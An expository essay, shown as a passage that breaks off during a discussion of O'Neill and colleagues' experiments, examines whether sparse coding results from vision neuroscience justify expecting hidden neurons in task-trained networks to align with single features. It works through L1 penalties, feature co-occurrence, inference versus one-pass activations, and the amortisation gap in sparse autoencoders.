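# Does sparse coding show that neurons in task-trained networks align with features?

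## Sparse coding of natural images and the argument drawn from it

Sparse coding represents each input as a weighted sum of a few elements from a larger set learned from many examples. Neuroscientists began using it in the 1990s to explain why cells in the visual cortex respond to edges. When they applied it to photographs of natural scenes, the learned elements looked like edges, with short strokes of light and dark, each at one place and one angle. The theory assigns a model neuron to every element, so each neuron stands for one simple pattern.

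Researchers who study what artificial neural networks compute would like to find neurons like that in networks trained to classify pictures, predict text or steer a robot. People often cite sparse coding as a reason to expect them, at least where few neurons are active at a time. The strength of this argument depends on what the image experiments found and how much of it holds in other settings.

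### Neurons, features and alignment

An artificial neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. The neurons between the input and output layers are *hidden neurons*. Each one computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, commonly the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the neuron's *activation*. In a network that names the animal in a photograph, a hidden neuron might have an activation of 0 for most photographs and 3.1 for a picture of a spaniel. Such a network is *task-trained*, meaning that training adjusts its weights to reduce a loss, which measures the error in its labels (or, in other networks, in its predictions or actions). The loss does not measure how well the network can reconstruct the photograph.

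A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents or uses, such as the presence of a dog's snout. The term is hard to define precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study of very small networks, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three working definitions but do not firmly adopt any. Synthetic data avoids this difficulty because its features are the variables the experimenter used to generate it.

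In *neuron alignment*, a single neuron represents one feature and no others, as when a neuron is active only for snouts. A *polysemantic* neuron responds to several unrelated features, such as snouts and bicycle wheels, while a *monosemantic* neuron responds to only one. *Superposition* means representing more features than there are neurons by giving the features overlapping directions in the space of activations. For example, a layer with two neurons, A and B, could represent three features if snouts activate A, wheels activate B, and trees activate both. A photograph of a snout and a wheel would then produce the same pattern as a photograph of a tree, but this confusion would cause little error overall if snouts and wheels seldom appear together.

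Many neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, clearly correspond to features such as curves, but Elhage and colleagues report that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. They also point out that alignment makes sense to ask about only where there is a *privileged basis*, meaning that something in the architecture or training distinguishes individual neurons from other directions in the same space. A ReLU does this because it acts on each neuron separately. A language model's word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, have no privileged basis, because one can apply a random linear transformation to them, undo it in the weights that follow, and get a model that behaves identically even though every axis means something different. Even with a privileged basis, features may not align with neurons.

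"Sparse" has two meanings here that are easy to confuse. *Feature sparsity* is how rarely a feature occurs in the data (snouts in one photograph out of fifty). *Activation sparsity* is how few neurons are active on an input, or how rarely a given neuron is active. Each neuron in the two-neuron layer above helps represent two of the three features (snouts, wheels and trees), however rare those features are.

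### The sparse coding objective

In its common modern form, sparse coding looks for the D and the a that give the minimum of

‖x − Da‖² + λ Σᵢ |aᵢ|

Here x is one input, written as a column of numbers. For a 16-by-16-pixel patch of a greyscale photograph, x holds 256 brightness values. D is the *dictionary*, a matrix whose columns are the learned elements, also called basis functions. Each column also has 256 entries, so it can be displayed as a small picture. The vector a holds the *coefficients*, with aᵢ the weight on element i. The product Da is the reconstruction of the patch, the sum of the elements after each is multiplied by its coefficient. The double bars with the square stand for the squared differences between patch and reconstruction, added up over the pixels. |aᵢ| is the size of a coefficient regardless of sign, and Σᵢ adds those sizes over all the elements. The positive constant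 λ sets how much the coefficient sizes count relative to the reconstruction error. If λ were zero, only the error would count, while if λ is very large, the best code is all zeros and the reconstruction is blank.

All patches share the dictionary D, but each has its own coefficients a, which an optimisation procedure solves for separately. Learning therefore minimises the average of this objective over many patches. The columns of D must also have a fixed length, because otherwise doubling every element of D and halving every coefficient would halve the penalty without changing any reconstruction. *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction* (Beyeler, Rounds and colleagues, 2019) reviews the non-negative variant, in which every column has length one.

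### What Olshausen and Field found

Simple cells are neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1). Physiologists describe their receptive fields, the patterns of light that drive them, as localised (confined to a small region), oriented (tuned to one angle) and bandpass (tuned to one range of coarseness). Several groups had trained learning algorithms on natural images to produce receptive fields with all three properties, but none had obtained a complete set. Principal component analysis, which finds orthogonal patterns along which the data vary most, gives patterns that spread over the whole image patch. It also gives much the same patterns for noise that has the frequency content of natural images but scrambled phases, so any orientation in those patterns does not come from edges.

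Olshausen and Field tried sparsity instead in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996). They used ten 512 × 512 pixel photographs of natural surroundings in the American Northwest. They filtered the photographs to even out the spatial frequencies and remove the highest ones, cut out patches of 16 × 16 pixels, and trained a dictionary of 192 elements that started as random patterns. The program solved for the coefficients of each patch, and after every hundred patches it adjusted the dictionary to lower the remaining error. The dictionary stabilized after about 4,000 adjustments, or 400,000 patches.

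Their penalty was slightly more general than the one above. They divided each coefficient by a scaling constant, applied a function S, and summed the results. For S they tried the absolute value, log(1 + x²) and −e^(−x²), and reported qualitatively similar results for all three; the main run used the logarithm. However, Perrinet (2015) writes in *Sparse models for Computer Vision* that the choice of penalty parameters has a major effect on whether edge-like fields emerge and needs proper tuning.

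The great majority of the 192 elements were localised, oriented and selective for a particular scale. The exceptions were a few low-frequency elements that spread more widely. Olshausen and Field evaluated the result in several ways, not all of which are relevant to the same claim.

They compared the elements with measurements from simple cells. The average bandwidth was 1.1 octaves, against about 1.5 in the cells, and the average ratio of length to width was 1.3, against about 2. They called this reasonably similar, which seems fair, though the learned elements are less elongated. They also mapped each unit's receptive field by presenting single spots of light at every position, as a physiologist might, and the results closely resembled the dictionary elements.

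The coefficients also became sparser with training. Their kurtosis, which is high when most values lie near zero and a few are very large, rose from 7.0 before training to 20 after it. Their entropy fell from 4.6 bits to 4.0, and the reconstruction missed only 10% of the variance in the images. The coefficients were already sparse before training, when the dictionary consisted of random patterns, because of the penalty.

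The most telling checks for the question of features and units used artificial data, where the right answer is known. Olshausen and Field made one set of images from a few randomly activated pixels, another from a few gratings (striped patterns that fill the patch), and a third from a few overlapping Gabor functions (short wave patterns that fade out at the sides). In each case the algorithm recovered the components. So when data really are sums of rarely active parts, sparse coding can find the parts, even ones that spread over the whole patch, although in photographs it finds localised strokes.

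A dictionary is *overcomplete* when it has more elements than the input has effective dimensions. The 1996 dictionary had 192 elements for 256 pixels, although filtering reduced the effective number of dimensions below 256. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, examined the overcomplete case. There the elements overlap, and several combinations can describe the same patch. The penalty leaves active only the elements needed to describe it, so a unit's response is no longer a purely linear function of the image. Overcompleteness is defined by the number of input dimensions, not the number of features, so a layer can have more units than inputs and still be *undercomplete* for alignment, with fewer units than there are features to represent.

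### Other routes to similar units

Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, also obtained edge filters, but without an explicit sparsity penalty. They used independent component analysis, treating each image patch as a mixture of unknown sources and training filters to make their outputs as statistically independent as possible. They learned 144 filters, one per pixel, from 17,595 patches of 12 × 12 pixels taken from four scenes of trees and leaves. The filters were localised and mostly oriented, and their outputs had an average kurtosis of 10.04, compared with 3.74 for principal components.

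Bell and Sejnowski attribute the sparsity to their choice of function rather than treating it as a by-product of independence. The sigmoid function in their algorithm amounts to an assumption that the sources have peaked, long-tailed distributions, and they suggest that both methods produce perhaps the sparsest outputs possible. They also found that the preparation of the images matters. Their own filters were crowded at the finest scales, but when they ran the algorithm on Olshausen's filtered photographs, they obtained elements at several scales, much like his.

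In this method, a filter output is one matrix multiplication, with no optimisation for each patch, which somewhat supports extending the argument to neural networks. Learning edge detectors from natural images evidently does not require the full sparse coding procedure. However, these detectors still came from an objective defined over the statistics of the input, in a single linear layer with as many units as pixels.

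Earlier work had restricted activity more severely. In competitive learning, which David Rumelhart and David Zipser presented in *Feature Discovery by Competitive Learning* (1985), units compete for each input and only the winner is active. This is the limit of activation sparsity. Mozer, in *Discovering Discrete Distributed Representations with Iterative Competitive Learning*, describes the scheme as sorting inputs into mutually exclusive clusters, with one unit for each cluster. Beyeler and colleagues note that with any such "local" code, N neurons can distinguish at most N situations. Rumelhart and Zipser presented competitive learning as one principle among others, and expected a more complete network to need different mechanisms for building associations between patterns.

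Földiák (1990), in *Forming sparse representations by local anti-Hebbian learning*, allowed several units to be active together but had them inhibit one another. According to 伊達 (2005), *自己組織化神経回路モデル (3)*, a set of lecture notes on self-organising networks, the inputs were 8 × 8 grids containing horizontal and vertical lines. There were 16 output units, one available for each of the eight horizontal and eight vertical lines. Three learning rules ran at the same time. Connections from inputs to outputs grew where both were active, which is Hebbian learning. Inhibition between two outputs changed until they fired together only as often as expected by chance, with probability p² if each fires with probability p. Each unit's threshold moved until its average activity was p. According to Drix, Hafner and Schmuker (2020), a family of later sparse coding networks, some with spiking neurons, also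 used inhibition between units to decorrelate their outputs.

### What holds by definition

The one-to-one match between elements and units in sparse coding is a modelling choice, not a discovery. The equation gives each element one coefficient, and the modeller calls that coefficient a neuron. Perrinet explicitly assumes, for simplicity, that the activity of a single neuron represents each coefficient. For Beyeler and colleagues, the number of basis functions is likewise the number of output neurons. Olshausen and Field already had 192 units for 192 elements when their dictionary was still random. Principal component analysis also has one unit per component, and nobody cites that as evidence that neurons stand for recognisable features.

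The experiments did discover the shape of the elements. Training produced simple strokes, but it could have produced 192 patterns that each mixed an edge on the left with some unrelated texture on the right. Every unit would still have corresponded to exactly one dictionary element, yet a person looking at the units would have called them polysemantic.

Researchers cannot check directly whether those strokes are the features of natural images, because photographs, unlike the artificial data, don't come with a list of true components. The evidence is that the strokes resemble the receptive fields of V1 cells and that an edge seems a natural unit of description. Most people find this persuasive for edges, but it is weaker evidence than recovering known components, and weaker still for properties that nobody can recognise at a glance.

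Sparse coding matches each neuron to a feature by definition. In a task-trained network, the neurons in a hidden layer exist before anyone has identified the features, and a feature may lie along any direction in activation space. A study of such a network therefore has to establish that its neurons match features.

### The transfer argument

Set out in steps, the argument from images to networks runs as follows.

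1. Sparse coding of natural images gives units that each stand for one feature.
2. Sparsity is the cause of this.
3. The hidden units of task-trained networks are sparse in their activity, or training can make them so.
4. Therefore the hidden units of those networks align with features.

For natural images, good evidence supports the claim that sparsity causes the learned elements to be localised and oriented. *Predictive Coding Theories of Cortical Function* (Jiang and Rao, 2021) provides the closest thing to a controlled comparison. It treats the penalty on the coefficients as a prior, which describes how likely different coefficients are before one sees the image. A heavy-tailed prior, which makes most coefficients nearly zero and a few large, produces localised and oriented elements from natural patches. A Gaussian prior, which is equivalent to a penalty on squared coefficients, produces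 more global ones. Perrinet makes the stronger claim that sparseness is sufficient to produce receptive fields like those of simple cells.

The argument above mentions only one of the two objectives that Olshausen and Field say are sufficient together. The code must be sparse, and it must preserve the information in the image. Sparsity alone is trivial to achieve, since a code of all zeros is maximally sparse. The edges emerge because the code must be sparse and still reconstruct every patch.

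Sparse activity in hidden units also does not show what those units respond to. Beyeler and colleagues warn neuroscientists that sparse activity in a brain area does not imply that the area implements sparse coding. There is also recent evidence that activity in V1 may be less sparse than people had thought. In the model, even a random dictionary produced sparse activity, with a kurtosis of 7.0.

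The inference from sparse coding to task-trained networks may fail for five reasons. First, sparse coding penalises coefficients that an optimiser finds for each input, whereas a hidden neuron's activation comes from one weighted sum and one nonlinearity, so "sparse" may describe two different quantities. Second, a hidden layer may have far fewer neurons than the task has features, in which case some features must share neurons or go unrepresented, however rare they are. Third, a loss on labels, predictions or actions may be the same whether a neuron represents one feature or three, as long as later layers can separate the mixture. Fourth, linear filters on pixels can detect edges, but a deep layer receives the outputs of other learned layers, and Olshausen and Field left the highly nonlinear responses of later visual stages as an open problem. Fifth, the strokes in the dictionary reflect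 the localised, oriented structure of natural images, and text, game positions or robot joint readings may have no comparable structure.

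## How a sparsity penalty ties features to single units

The core of the transfer argument is sound. In layers that treat every direction in activation space alike, features have no tendency to line up with single neurons, but a sparsity penalty can create one. With two features and two neurons, we can work out by hand when it does.

### Why the axes of a linear layer mean nothing

A hidden layer without a nonlinearity multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W to give activations h = Wx. The next layer multiplies those by V, so the output is VWx. Suppose we replace h with Oh, where O is a rotation matrix, and V with VOᵀ, where Oᵀ is the reverse rotation. The output becomes VOᵀOWx, and the two rotations cancel to leave VWx. Every input therefore gives the same output and the same loss as before.

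The neurons, however, have changed. Suppose one was active for snouts and the other for wheels. After a 45-degree rotation, the first neuron's activation is proportional to snouts plus wheels, and the second's to wheels minus snouts. Only rotations of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees put each feature on its own axis, and the loss does not favor them, so we should expect mixed neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) notes that neurons in layers without a privileged basis are polysemantic even when there are exactly as many neurons as features.

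Weight decay, the usual penalty on squared weights, does not tie features to single units, because a rotation leaves the sum of a matrix's squared entries unchanged. A penalty on squared activations fails for the same reason. Without such penalties, any invertible transformation fits equally well, as with word embeddings. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) notes that finding the true factors of a linear model therefore takes some further constraint or penalty.

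A ReLU breaks the symmetry because rotating its inputs changes what the network computes. Suppose two neurons receive weighted sums of 1 and −1. The ReLU turns these into activations of 1 and 0. A 45-degree rotation before the ReLU would change the sums to 0 and −√2. The ReLU would then output 0 for both, and no later weights could recover the 1.

An *L1 penalty*, which sums the absolute values of the activations as sparse coding does with its coefficients, breaks the symmetry in a different way. Rotating the activations can leave the output unchanged, but it changes the penalty. For example, activations of 1 and 0 have a total size of 1, while the rotated activations, 0.71 and −0.71, have a total size of 1.41.

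Elhage and colleagues mention both methods for giving a toy network a privileged basis. They chose the ReLU, but when the hidden neurons had biases (constants added to the weighted sums), training made all the biases positive, which kept the neurons in the range where a ReLU changes nothing. In that range one can rotate the layer freely again, so the axes may not matter in a trained network even if its architecture includes a ReLU.

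### Two features and two neurons

Suppose two features are each present with probability p, independently of each other, and each has the value 1 when present and 0 when absent. One code gives each feature its own neuron, and a second code is the first rotated by 45 degrees. Both codes preserve all the information, so only the L1 penalty can distinguish them.

| Features present | Probability | L1 cost, one neuron each | L1 cost, rotated 45° |
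|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly one | 2p(1 − p) | 1 | √2 |
| Both | p² | 2 | √2 |
| Expected cost | | 2p | √2(2p − p²) |

When one feature is present, the rotated code spreads it over two neurons and incurs a larger penalty than the aligned code. When both are present, their contributions to one rotated neuron cancel, so only the other neuron is active and the penalty is smaller than for two separate neurons. The aligned code therefore has the lower penalty on average when lone features are common enough relative to pairs. This requires 2p < √2(2p − p²), which simplifies to p < 2 − √2, or about 0.586.

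With p = 0.1, the expected penalty is 0.20 for the aligned code and 0.27 for the rotated one. As p approaches zero, the rotated code's penalty becomes 41% higher than the aligned code's. With p = 0.8, the aligned code has the higher penalty, at 1.60 compared with 1.36.

For a rotation by θ between 0 and 45 degrees, the expected penalty is 2p cos θ + 2p(1 − p) sin θ. This rises to a single peak and then falls, so it is always lowest at 0 or 45 degrees. For p = 0.1 the peak is at 42 degrees, so gradient descent on the penalty alone would reach an aligned code from every starting angle except those within about three degrees of 45.

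The comparison assumes that activations keep a fixed overall scale. Sparse coding ensures this by fixing the length of the dictionary elements, and a task-trained network needs an equivalent constraint, such as weight decay alongside the L1 penalty.

### Features that occur together

Without the assumption of independence, each feature still occurs with probability p, but when one is present the other is present with probability c, so both occur together with probability pc. The expected penalty is still 2p for the aligned code and is √2(2p − pc) for the rotated code. The p cancels from the comparison, and the aligned code has the lower penalty only if c is below 0.586.

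Rarity alone, then, does not produce alignment. Two features that each occur in 1% of inputs cost 0.020 when aligned. The rotated code costs 0.024 if c is 0.3, but only 0.017 if c is 0.8. In the rotated code, one neuron represents the pair and the other represents the difference between its members. If the two features are a dog's snout and a dog's ears, one might reasonably call the pair a dog's head and consider it a better feature. But if they are properties that merely happen to coincide in the training data, the neuron for the pair would look polysemantic.

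Alignment is somewhat more likely to hold when two features have unequal frequencies. It gives the lower sparsity penalty whenever the probability that both features appear together is below 29% of the sum of their frequencies. If one feature is less than about 41% as common as the other, this condition is met even if the rarer one never appears alone.

A similar threshold appears in work on sparse autoencoders, which are networks that reconstruct their input (usually the activations of another network) through a layer in which few units are active at a time. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, cap the number of active units instead of using an L1 penalty. In one of their cases, an autoencoder has three concepts to represent and two units, both of which may be active. It can give concepts B and C a unit each and ignore A, or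 it can use one unit for both A and B and the other for C. By their inequality, the shared unit gives lower error when A is present in more than half of the inputs that contain B.

Mencattini and colleagues stress that how often concepts occur together matters, not how strongly they correlate. The two-neuron example is consistent with this. When features are independent and p = 0.7, the rotated code has the lower sparsity penalty even though the correlation is zero. The aligned code has the lower penalty when p = 0.01 and c = 0.5, where the correlation is about 0.5. Neither calculation closely describes a real network. Mencattini and colleagues, for example, assume that concepts are at right angles to one another and that units are plain sums of concepts.

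### Neurons that cannot have negative activations

Sparse coding allows negative coefficients, and the rotated code uses them. A ReLU neuron can't output negative values, so it would need a bias to represent "wheels minus snouts" in a photograph that contains only a snout. The bias adds to the L1 penalty on every input, including empty ones, and raises the rotated code's expected penalty to (2p + 1)/√2, which is more than the aligned code's 2p at any feature frequency p. With non-negative activations, the aligned code also has the lower penalty when features are correlated, as long as each sometimes appears alone and the code must represent every input exactly.

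Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, work out a general version that penalizes squared activations and squared weights. Their network must reproduce several source variables exactly through non-negative neurons. A neuron that mixes two sources needs a bias large enough to offset their lowest joint value. If both sources sometimes reach their minimum together, that bias is the sum of the biases that two separate neurons would need. The square of a sum exceeds the sum of the squares, so separate neurons incur a smaller penalty. If the sources are never low together, the mixed neuron needs a smaller bias and can have the lower penalty.

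Their theorem depends mostly on which extreme combinations of values occur in the data, but also on correlations. In one test they removed a single data point from a corner of the distribution, and the best code changed from one source per neuron to a mixture. That sensitivity depends on requiring exact reconstruction. When they gave one corner of a square a probability of 0.01 and penalized reconstruction errors lightly enough, the code mixed the sources even though the corner was still in the data.

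They also trained a small nonlinear network on a task. Each image contained one lit pixel, and the network reported which region the pixel was in and its position within that region. With ReLUs and penalties on squared activations and weights, separate hidden neurons represented region and position when the two varied independently. Without those constraints, the neurons did not separate the two variables. Mixing also increased as the experimenters removed corner combinations from the data. This supports the idea that an activity penalty can align neurons with features in a task-trained network, though this was an energy penalty rather than a sparsity penalty, and the task involved only two variables.

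### When sparse coding recovers the true elements

The same considerations explain when sparse coding recovers the components that generated its data. It can recover them only up to order and scale, because the data determine neither.

The data must be weighted sums of underlying causes. Olshausen and Field built their artificial images this way. If the causes combine differently, as when one object hides another, no dictionary of the assumed kind is correct. There must also be at least one unit per cause.

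The two-neuron calculation shows why the causes should be rare and not too dependent on one another. If two causes nearly always appear together, one element for the pair incurs a lower sparsity penalty than two separate elements, and the data contain few examples of one cause without the other, so there is little evidence against the combined element.

The elements must not be too similar either. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for two at a right angle. If two elements of length one have a cosine similarity of 0.95, either can replace the other with a squared error below 10%, and a modest sparsity penalty can outweigh an error of that size.

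The exact conditions depend on the model. In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell and colleagues prove a necessary and sufficient condition for non-negative networks that have squared penalties, more units than inputs, and more inputs than causes. The data must spread widely enough to enclose an ellipse whose shape depends on how much the elements overlap. Overlap can make the best code mix causes it would otherwise separate, or the reverse. For dictionary learning, the wider family that includes sparse coding, they regard a condition by Hu and Huang (2023) as the state of the art. It guarantees recovery but may be stricter than necessary. They write that it is still unknown under what conditions sparse coding produces the edge-like elements that made it famous.

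### Special axes, aligned features and exclusive neurons

Discussions of sparsity often run together three claims about a layer:

- The axes are special, so that rotating the activations would change the network's output or its penalty.
- A feature lies on an axis, so that its presence changes the activation of one neuron only.
- An axis carries only one feature, so that no other feature changes that neuron's activation.

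A sparsity penalty can make the neuron axes special without aligning features with them. With an L1 penalty and c = 0.8, for example, the code at 45 degrees has the lowest penalty. The penalty still breaks the rotation symmetry, but it favours neurons that mix features.

A sparsity penalty can also put every feature on an axis without giving each one its own neuron. Suppose two independent features, each active with probability p, both add 1 to the activation of the same neuron. The expected L1 penalty is 2p, the same as for two separate neurons, because the absolute value of a sum of positive numbers equals the sum of their absolute values. A squared penalty would discourage this sharing, since it is 4 for one activation of 2 but only 2 in total for two activations of 1. Dorrell and colleagues (2024) note that when the extreme values of the sources combine freely, separate neurons have the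 lower activity penalty for every power above one, but with L1 a mixed code may be equally good.

If one feature instead adds 1 to the shared neuron's activation and the other subtracts 1, the neuron is inactive when both features are present. The expected L1 penalty then falls to 2p(1 − p), which is lower than if each feature had its own neuron. Only the rest of the objective can then keep the features apart.

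In sparse coding, reconstruction error discourages two features from sharing a unit. Each unit has one dictionary element, and if that element represents two orthogonal causes with opposite signs, it misses half the squared length of the input whenever either cause appears alone. In a network, the next layer can separate two features that share a neuron, because one ReLU can pick out the neuron's positive activations and another its negative ones. Errors arise only when both features are present, which for p = 0.01 happens in one input in ten thousand. As features become rarer, the relative saving from aligning them with axes grows, while the error that would discourage two of them from sharing an axis shrinks.

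*What Causes Polysemanticity?* finds that random starting weights can put two unrelated features on one neuron even when the layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, lists sparsity-inducing regularisation among the influences that can keep both features there.

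## Coefficients found by inference and activations from one forward pass

The calculations so far assumed that a code takes the values with the lowest penalty. A sparse coding solver searches for those values, but a hidden layer computes ReLU(Wx + b) once for each input, with weights W and biases b fixed by training. The solver's coefficients therefore differ from the layer's activations when dictionary elements overlap.

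### How a solver finds the coefficients

There is generally no formula for the best coefficients. Bowren (2021), in *A Sparse Coding Interpretation of Neural Networks and Theoretical Implications*, writes out the condition that each coefficient must satisfy, and it contains the coefficients of all the units with overlapping elements. Solvers therefore start from a guess and improve it. A common one is the iterative soft-thresholding algorithm, or ISTA. If the coefficients must be non-negative and all start at zero, it works roughly like this:

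1. Each unit computes its *drive*, the inner product of its dictionary element with the input, which is large when the two have a similar pattern.
2. Each unit subtracts *inhibition* from its drive. Every other active unit contributes its coefficient times the inner product of the two elements, so units with orthogonal elements do not inhibit each other.
3. Each unit subtracts a threshold λ. What remains is its new coefficient, or zero if the result is negative.
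4. The units repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new coefficients until nothing changes.

In symbols, one round replaces every coefficient by

aᵢ ← max(0, dᵢ·x − Σⱼ≠ᵢ (dᵢ·dⱼ) aⱼ − λ)

The threshold is λ if the objective halves the squared error, as Bowren's does, and λ/2 if it doesn't. Practical solvers usually move the coefficients only part of the way in each round so they don't overshoot.

The locally competitive algorithm (LCA), which Rozell and colleagues proposed in 2008, runs much the same competition in continuous time. Each unit has an internal state that moves towards the unit's drive minus its inhibition, and only units whose state is above the threshold inhibit the others.

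*Relating sparse and predictive coding to divisive normalization* (Lian and Burkitt, 2025) describes an equivalent two-layer wiring. Neurons in the first layer compute the error, which is the input minus the current reconstruction. Units in the second layer receive that error, and their responses feed back to reduce it. Once some units have accounted for part of the input, that part no longer drives any others, an effect called *explaining away*.

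### Three elements in two dimensions

Suppose each input has two pixels and the dictionary has three elements: d₁ = (1, 0) for the left pixel, d₂ = (0, 1) for the right pixel, and d₃ = (0.707, 0.707) for both together. The elements d₁ and d₂ are orthogonal, and each has an inner product of 0.707 with d₃. Let λ = 0.75 and let the input be (1, 1), which is d₃ at a strength of 1.414.

| Round | Units 1 and 2: drive minus inhibition | Units 1 and 2: coefficient | Unit 3: drive minus inhibition | Unit 3: coefficient |
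|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.41 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0 | 1.06 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 1.41 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0 | 1.37 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0 | 1.41 | 0.66 |

No units are active at the start of round 1, so there is no inhibition. The result is the same as one forward pass through a ReLU layer whose weights are the dictionary elements and whose biases are all −0.75, and all three units become active. From round 2 on, inhibition from unit 3 keeps units 1 and 2 below the threshold, except for slight activity in round 3 caused by taking full-size steps. In the end, only unit 3 represents the input, and further rounds change nothing.

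For an input of d₃ at any strength c above λ, the solver activates only unit 3, at c − λ. The unexplained part of the input is then λd₃, whose inner product with d₁ or d₂ is 0.707λ. This is below the threshold however large c is. In the forward pass, units 1 and 2 receive 0.707c, which exceeds 0.75 once c exceeds 1.06.

| Strength of d₃ | Coefficients from inference (units 1, 2, 3) | Activations from one pass (units 1, 2, 3) |
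|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0.25 | 0, 0, 0.25 |
| 1.414 | 0, 0, 0.66 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.66 |
| 5 | 0, 0, 4.25 | 2.79, 2.79, 4.25 |

Brightening the same pattern therefore takes the one-pass layer from one active unit to three. A higher threshold θ would make the units fire more rarely but wouldn't fix this, because unit 3 would still be active alone only for strengths between θ and 1.414θ. The extra activity also represents the same light twice. At strength 5 the input is (3.54, 3.54), but the sum of the elements weighted by the one-pass activations is (5.79, 5.79). Weighting them by the solver's coefficients gives (3.01, 3.01), which is slightly low because the penalty shrinks the coefficients.

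The solver can still misidentify the causes of an input. If two separate causes lit the left and right pixels, the correct elements are d₁ and d₂, which together fit the input (1, 1) perfectly. But their total coefficient size is 2, compared with 1.414 for d₃, so the solver always picks d₃. Preferring the smaller total usually identifies the true causes only if such coincidences are rare.

When all the elements are orthogonal, they don't inhibit each other, and one pass gives the exact solution. Bowren shows that for non-negative coefficients this solution is a ReLU with a bias of −λ, and so interprets convolutional networks as stacks of a special form of non-negative sparse coding. This is about the strongest case for treating activations as coefficients, but Bowren points out two weaknesses. Nothing in the probabilistic model behind sparse coding justifies assuming orthogonal elements,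 and the derivation fails for positive biases, so a network would have to keep its biases negative. Orthogonality also rules out every overcomplete dictionary, since an input with two pixels, for example, has room for only two orthogonal elements.

Denil (2012), in *Recklessly Approximate Sparse Coding*, makes the more modest claim that features from a simple threshold are an approximate solution to a non-negative sparse coding problem. The three-element example gives an idea of how rough the approximation is. The forward pass is only the first iteration of the solver, so it leaves out the competition between elements, which starts in the second.

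### What a unit adds and what drives it

A dictionary element, or basis function, is the pattern a unit adds to the reconstruction, while a receptive field is the input pattern that drives the unit. They are easy to confuse because a solver uses the same numbers for both. In Lian and Burkitt's network, the feedback connections carry the reconstruction through the matrix D, and the feedforward connections carry the error through its transpose. But the error depends on the activity of all the other units, so a unit's response depends on more than its own weights.

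Suppose an experimenter maps unit 3's receptive field with single spots of light. A spot on the left pixel activates unit 1, which accounts for the spot, so unit 3 does not respond at any brightness. The same happens with unit 2 when the spot is on the right pixel. The experimenter would therefore find no receptive field for unit 3, although its basis function covers both pixels. In the one-pass layer, unit 3 would respond to any spot brighter than 1.06.

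Now suppose the left pixel is lit at 3 and the right at 1. With λ still at 0.75, inference gives unit 1 a coefficient of 1.56 and unit 3 a coefficient of 0.97. If the left pixel brightens to 4, unit 1 rises to 2.56 and unit 3 does not change. If only the right pixel brightens, to 1.5, unit 3 rises to 1.68. Over this range, unit 3's coefficient depends only on the dimmer pixel. The pixels that affect it have changed with the input, but its basis function is still (0.707, 0.707).

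The difference can be smaller in practice. When Olshausen and Field mapped their units' receptive fields with spots, the fields closely resembled the dictionary elements. However, their dictionary had fewer elements than pixels, so there was less overlap between elements to resolve.

A hidden neuron in a task-trained network also has incoming weights, which determine what drives it, and outgoing weights, which determine what it adds to the next layer. Nothing like a reconstruction error pushes the two to match. People who label a neuron by looking at the photographs that activate it most are describing its receptive field. In sparse coding, the one-to-one match that holds by definition is between units and basis functions rather than receptive fields, so it lends little support to such a label.

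### The amortisation gap

One can train an encoder to map inputs directly to codes instead of running a solver on every input. Statisticians call this *amortised inference*. *Poisson Variational Autoencoder* (Vafaii, Galor and Yates, 2024) traces the term to finance, where it means spreading out a cost. Here the heavy computation happens during training, and each later input takes little computation to encode. Sparse autoencoders use this kind of encoder. They share sparse coding's objective but compute the code with a single weighted sum and nonlinearity. The *amortisation gap* is the difference between the best code that such an encoder can produce and the best code that exists. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for every input.

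To some extent, training can find better weights than the dictionary elements themselves. In the three-element example, incoming weights of (1, −1) would let unit 1 respond to the left pixel and stay silent for d₃ at every strength. A sparsity penalty during training could encourage weights like these. But no weights and bias would make unit 3 respond to d₃ and stay silent for d₁ or d₂ alone, as it should. The input d₃ at strength s lies halfway between d₁ at strength 1.414s and d₂ at strength 1.414s. A weighted sum at a midpoint is the average of the sums at the two ends, so a ReLU neuron that is silent at both ends is also silent in the middle.

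O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove more generally that an encoder with one linear map and one ReLU cannot recover every sparse code. In their setting, there are N possible sources, of which at most K are active at a time, and K is at least two. The sources combine linearly into an input with M dimensions, where M is smaller than N but large enough that, according to the theory of compressed sensing, a good solver could recover the sources. The three-element example does not meet this last condition when two sources may be active.

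The proof starts from the assumption that the encoder could recover the sources exactly. For N inputs, each with a different single active source, the encoder's weighted sums before the ReLU form an N-by-N table with one row per input. Each diagonal entry must equal the strength of that input's active source, and all other entries must be zero or negative so that the ReLU outputs zero for them.

Suppose sources 1 and 2 are active together. The weighted sums are linear, so the new row is the sum of the two old rows, and unit 1 receives its correct value plus source 2's contribution. That contribution must be zero because unit 1 must still give the correct strength. The same holds for every pair of sources, so the table has nonzero entries only on its diagonal, and its N rows are linearly independent. But the rows are all computed from an M-dimensional input, so at most M of them can be independent.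 This is a contradiction because M is less than N.

The theorem is a worst-case result about perfectly recovering every allowed code. O'Neill and colleagues explain in an appendix that it is compatible with earlier results, in which a ReLU autoencoder that starts close to the true dictionary recovers most randomly drawn codes with high probability. A one-pass layer could therefore fail on some allowed codes and still be right almost all the time. How much accuracy it loses in practice has to be measured.

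O'Neill and colleagues used 16 sources, 8 input dimensions and 3 active sources per input in their main synthetic experiments. They scored each method by the correlation between its coefficients and the true ones, where 1 is perfect.

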